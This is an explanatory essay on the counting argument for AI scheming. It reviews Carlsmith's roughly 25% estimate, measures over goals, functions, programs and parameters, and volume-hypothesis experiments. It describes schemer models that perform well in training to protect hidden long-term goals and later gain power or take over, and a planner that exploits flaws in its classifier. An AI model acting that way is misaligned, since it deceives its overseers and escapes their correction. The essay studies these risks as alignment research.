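Like the rest of his argument, Carlsmith's estimate of about 25% assumes a goal-directed model that understands its situation. It also assumes that the model is somewhat above human level and was trained with reinforcement learning on varied, long, real-world tasks. The estimate is the probability of scheming, not of AI takeover, and it includes models for which gaining power is only part of the reason they perform well, as long as it is a substantial part.

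Carlsmith finds it easy to imagine training landing on a schemer-like goal, because such goals seem common among possible goals. But when he spells out how this would happen, four things have to be true together. The model has to acquire a long-term goal, good performance has to protect that goal, the goal has to have a good enough chance of gaining power, and training can't select too strongly against scheming. If each condition had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 41%. At 60% each, it would be 13%. These numbers are invented, but they show how much moderate doubts about each step can lower the total probability. Multiplying can also make scheming look too unlikely, because some of the other reasons to scheme that Carlsmith considers don't require a model to protect its own goal.

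He also expects the probability to depend on what developers do. Training on shorter tasks might lower it. So might more intensive adversarial training before the model understands its situation. In adversarial training, developers look for situations that make a model misbehave and train it on them. The probability would be higher for more powerful models, because they would have a better chance of escaping or taking over. In his 2024 reply to critics, Carlsmith gave no new figure, but he wrote that if all the arguments for scheming turned out to be bogus, this would be an important update to his estimate of the overall risk from AI.

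## What should be counted: goals, functions, programs or parameter settings?

The counting argument needs a way to compare the sizes of sets of possible AIs. Carlsmith admits in a footnote that the space of possible goals isn't well defined and seems to be infinite. For example, a model could want paperclips for the next million years, or for a million years and a day, and so on. He therefore needs a measure and not just a count. He adds that a network's parameters can take only finitely many settings on a real computer, so we could count those if necessary.

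Counting parameter settings may give a different result from counting goals, because many settings can produce the same behaviour and many behaviours can serve the same goal. We could also count functions, which pair every possible input with an output, or the programs that compute those functions. Schemers might be a large majority on one of these counts and a small minority on another.

### A random chord

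A nineteenth-century puzzle called Bertrand's paradox shows how much the choice can matter. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. A chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle, is drawn at random. The problem is to find the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle.

If we choose the two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. We can turn the triangle so that one corner is at one endpoint, and the chord is then longer than the triangle's side only if its other end lands on the opposite third of the circle. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2, because the point must lie in the inner half of the radius. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the disc, the answer is 1/4, because the midpoint must fall inside a circle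 with half the radius and so a quarter of the area.

These calculations are all correct, but each spreads probability evenly over a different quantity, so the question has no answer until we know how the chord is drawn. Belrose and Pope cite the paradox in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* as a reason to distrust the principle of indifference. Another critic of counting arguments compared the problem to a Mercator map, on which Greenland looks almost as large as Africa. Describing a network by its goal simplifies something very complicated into something we can picture, which may distort the relative sizes of the things we are counting.

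The choice would matter less if every sensible measure gave the same result. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's post argued that this holds for misalignment, because most goals differ from human values on any measure that seems reasonable. That may be right, but the argument for scheming needs a narrower comparison, because reward-on-the-episode seekers are misaligned too. Even if aligned models are rare on every measure, whether schemers outnumber reward seekers could still depend on which measure is used.

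### Functions

Belrose and Pope count functions in their argument about overfitting. Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems (10,000 × 10,000) and 19,999 possible answers, from 0 to 19,998. A function can give any answer to any problem, so the number of functions is

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828

The training data fix the answers to 992 problems. This rules out all but about one function in 10^4,267, but it still leaves 19,999^99,999,008 functions, or about 10^430,096,561.

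Only one of the remaining functions is addition. Belrose and Pope could not compute the share that get more than half of the test problems right, because their software rounded it to zero. If we test on all the remaining problems, a rough calculation puts the share near 1 in 10^185,000,000. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fit would practically never learn to add. Real networks do generalise to new addition problems, so SGD does not pick functions at random.

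This count wouldn't support scheming even if SGD did pick functions at random. Almost all the functions that fit the 992 answers give meaningless answers elsewhere. Likewise, almost all the functions that fit an AI's training data would produce noise in new situations, and a model that produces noise isn't pursuing paperclips or anything else. Many of the functions are also too complex for a small network to represent. Writing one down would take about 179 megabytes, the size of a network with about 45 million 32-bit parameters.

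Belrose considers functions the most natural thing to count, and thinks the versions of the counting argument based on programs or parameter settings are much weaker. Evan Hubinger agrees that counting functions doesn't work, but says the arguments he likes were always about the ways of implementing a function.

### Programs

Hubinger explains the difference with a set of data points that lie on a line. A learner could draw the line, or memorise the points and output anything elsewhere. Many different programs draw the same line, although there may seem to be only one way to draw it and a huge number of ways to memorise. For example, each way of adding comments or other useless material to the shortest program gives another program for the line.

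We can make this exact by imagining a computer that reads its program from a tape whose bits are set by fair coin flips. The tape begins with a particular L-bit program with probability 2^−L. The computer ignores the bits after the program, so they can be anything. Of the possible 1,000-bit tapes, 2^900 begin with a given 100-bit program, but only 2^100 begin with a given 900-bit program.

This changes the result for addition. A program that memorises the 992 answers needs about 14,000 bits to store them, while a program that adds might need 500. The memorising programs can give any answers to the other problems. Each extra stored answer can take 19,999 values, but it also makes the program about 14.3 bits longer, which divides the probability of each version by 19,999. The two effects cancel, so addition outweighs all the memorising programs together by more than 2^13,000 to 1.

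Belrose objected that this isn't really indifference, because it gives short programs exponentially more weight. Hubinger answered that it is indifferent about each bit, and the preference for short programs follows from that. Both are right, because a measure that is even over bits can be very uneven over programs, as with the chord.

Belrose's more serious objection is that deep learning adjusts the parameters of a network whose structure, size and running time the developers have already fixed, rather than searching over programs of different lengths. Hubinger accepted that program length is a badly wrong guide to neural networks in some respects, but said the approach is easy to adapt to programs of a fixed size. His main point was that any formal account of learning should at least predict that networks generalise, which a count of functions doesn't do.

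Even if we accept programs as a model of learning, it's unclear whether counting them favors schemers. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's post imagines a program that ends with "the goal is", followed by whatever random bits are in memory. Almost any bits would do for a schemer, but a model with one particular goal needs particular bits. Suppose the goal takes up 50 bits, one in a thousand settings of those bits motivates scheming, and only one setting makes the model want reward. There are then about 2^40, or a trillion, schemers for every reward seeker. But the two are equally likely if a schemer's program also needs 40 more bits of code than a reward seeker's, which is only enough to store five letters of ordinary text.

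The commenter would reply that anyone who assumes a powerful AI has already assumed that it can plan and deceive, so the extra machinery might add almost nothing to the program's length. This is reasonable for general abilities, but a schemer would still need some instruction to use them for scheming. The lengths also depend on the programming language. Carlsmith notes that theorists often ignore this because changing the language adds at most a constant to the length of any program, and he isn't sure when such constants matter. A constant of 40 bits could decide the result in this example.

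He also warns against defining "simple" circularly. If a simple goal just means one that takes up a lot of the space, then saying that training prefers simple goals only repeats the count and adds no evidence. We need to define simplicity separately and then check whether training favours it.

### Parameter settings

Parameter settings are closer to what SGD works on, and there are finitely many of them, as Carlsmith points out in a footnote. But counting them still isn't neutral. About half of the numbers a computer can store in the usual 32-bit format lie between −1 and 1, so giving every stored value equal weight is quite different from spreading weight evenly along the number line. Researchers usually measure the volume of a set of networks instead, which is the probability that a network falls in the set when we draw its parameters from the random distribution that developers use to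 start training.

In a 2022 talk on deceptive alignment, Hubinger said that essentially only one model wants exactly what its developers want, while a huge number are deceptive. A critic replied that "only one saint" makes no sense if we count parameter settings, because many settings give the same network. For example, we can rearrange the neurons in a layer of 1,000 neurons, along with their connections, in about 10^2,567 ways without changing what the network does. Hubinger answered that he had been simplifying for a talk.

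Rearranging neurons doesn't favour schemers or saints, since a schemer and a saint with the same architecture have about the same number of rearrangements. But one could be favoured if it leaves more parameters free to vary. A function that needs fewer exact parameter values takes up more volume in parameter space, just as a shorter program leaves more of the tape free.

The volume hypothesis holds that networks generalise because, among the functions that fit the training data, those that generalise take up most of the volume in parameter space. The strongest version is that training is like drawing networks at random until one fits the data. Pérez, Louis and Camargo (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, found early evidence for this when two variants of SGD produced particular functions about as often as random sampling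 would have. Mingard and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, reported the close match with random sampling that Carlsmith cites, and smaller differences that depended on the training settings.

Later tests are less favourable to the strong version. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tried to explain why two earlier studies disagreed. Peleg and Hein drew random networks until they found ones that fitted up to 32 training examples, and these generalised worse than networks trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues estimated volumes with larger training sets, and found that the typical network that fitted the data often generalised at least as well as one trained with SGD.

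Pakman and colleagues used networks in which every parameter is either +1 or −1, so the smallest network had 2^75,958 possible settings. They could not test them all, so they used a random walk that changes a few parameters at a time and steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. They estimated how common each combination is from the corrections the walk needs to visit them all equally often. The table gives the results for the smallest network on recognising handwritten digits, where guessing would score 10%. Gradient descent here uses every training example at each step, while SGD uses small batches.

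| Training examples | Typical random network that fits | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

The gap shrinks as the training set grows, but it doesn't disappear. Most of the other networks and datasets showed the same trend. The number of settings falls steeply on either side of the typical accuracy, so gradient descent found networks that random sampling would almost never produce. These were small networks with unusual parameters, and the gap might close with enough data, but the results show that training can strongly favour some settings over others that fit the data equally well.

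How well random sampling generalises also depends on the architecture. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied a simplified model that reconstructs a hidden matrix by multiplying several others together. They proved that random sampling does worse as the model gets wider, until the training data no longer help. In a related setting, it improves as the model gets deeper, until it generalises perfectly. Gradient descent generalised well throughout their experiments. So even if we knew what share of the volume schemers take up, we could not assume that training would produce them in that proportion.

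### The volume around one network

Researchers have also begun to measure volumes in language models. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from a trained network and move away from it in random directions. In each direction they find the distance r at which the network's outputs have changed by more than a small fixed amount. For a network with n parameters, the ordinary volume of the region is

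volume ∝ average of rⁿ over all directions

Because n, the number of parameters, is so large, a few rare directions account for nearly all of the volume. With 31 million parameters, a direction in which the region extends 1% further contributes more than 10^130,000 times as much to the volume. A random sample nearly always misses the longest directions, so the simple estimate is far too low. Scherlis and Belrose improve it by using information from the training algorithm to sample flatter directions more often. They also weight the region by the starting distribution, since some directions never change the outputs and would otherwise make the volume infinite.

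For Pythia 31M, a small language model, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a random draw of parameter settings would land in the region around the trained network with a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000. They don't know how close this estimate is to the truth. The region's estimated volume shrank during training, and in a separate image model it was smaller for a network they had deliberately trained to generalise badly. They consider these results broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis, though they think its strongest version is probably false for real networks. They prefer a version in which the probability of training ending in each separate region is proportional to that region's volume.

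They hope such estimates will eventually help detect scheming, but the volume around one network isn't a measure of the total volume of schemers, because schemers with different goals could occupy a vast number of separate regions. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, point out that a class of networks can take up the most volume overall even if each of its regions is small. In two of their tasks, training did not find the largest of the regions they measured, and they suggest this might be because many small regions together take up more volume.

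The method also defines a region by what the network does on a sample of inputs, so the same region could contain both a schemer and a saint if they behave identically on that sample. The comparison would also have to be extremely precise. An error of 0.001% in the exponent for Pythia would change the probability by a factor of 10^3,600, while the majority of schemers in Carlsmith's made-up example was only about 10^30 to 1.

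### Goals

We could still count goals directly if they were basic to the explanation. The philosopher Michael Huemer would allow indifference only about such variables. If X explains Y, we may spread probability evenly over the values of X, but we must derive the probabilities for Y from those for X. For example, if we know that a machine draws chords by choosing two endpoints, we should spread probability evenly over the endpoints and answer 1/3.

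Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's rule, but they see it as the most plausible way to rescue the counting argument. If a model's goal explains its behaviour, we could be indifferent about goals without being indifferent about functions, so the comparison with overfitting would fail. This assumes what they call goal realism, the view that a model has something like a slot that contains its goal, and separate machinery that pursues whatever is in the slot. They think it's more likely that a model learns many habits for different situations, and that a "goal" is our way of summarising them.

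One of their reasons is that a separate slot for goals would be inefficient, because the machinery would have to keep information that might serve any possible goal, when training could instead specialise it for one. They also argue that a system needn't pursue an explicit objective it contains. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many possible plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Given more plans to choose from, it would find ones that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It wouldn't start blackmailing the hospital. The example shows that an internal score can fail to act as a goal, but the planner has no picture of its own situation, and the counting argument assumes a model that does.

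Their other example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that natural selection can't make frogs aim at flies rather than at small black dots, because a frog catches the same flies either way. Belrose and Pope answer that natural selection only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. That answer works for frogs, but people worry about what schemers would do in a situation that training may never include, a real chance to take power.

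Carlsmith replied that he had seen little reason to accept Huemer's rule. He also thinks that explicit goals explain behaviour. For example, wanting to go to New York would be part of why he booked a flight there. He agrees that scheming would be a much stranger idea if models had goals only in a loose sense, but he doesn't expect this to be true of models that plan as strategically as people do. Belrose later said that the post was never meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals.

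The New York example supports the claim that goals are real, but Huemer's rule is that we should derive probabilities from the more basic level of explanation where there is one. The wish that explains the flight has an explanation of its own. In a neural network, the starting parameters, the training data and SGD explain which goal the model ends up with. Under Huemer's rule, we would therefore have to go back to the parameters even if goal realism is true.

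Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, suggested a way to connect goals with what a network computes. He sympathized with the objection that nobody knows the right measure. The goals of getting reward, or anything that almost perfectly tracks it, might together have a measure at least as large as that of all long-run goals. Listing long-run goals, from paperclips to happiness, doesn't rule this out, because each could have a tiny measure.

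But Greenblatt thinks there is also a sound intuition behind the counting argument. To do well in training, a network may have to make many predictions about the distant future, but it needs to compute only one quantity that tracks reward almost perfectly. A random weighted sum of the network's internal signals would then be much more likely to reflect long-run outcomes than to match reward almost exactly. This reasoning assumes that the model has a goal slot and has to aim deliberately at reward to do well. It also treats the goal as a random pick from the network's signals, whereas SGD strengthens the signals that improve the score. Researchers could test part of the idea by sampling such sums from a trained model and checking what they predict.
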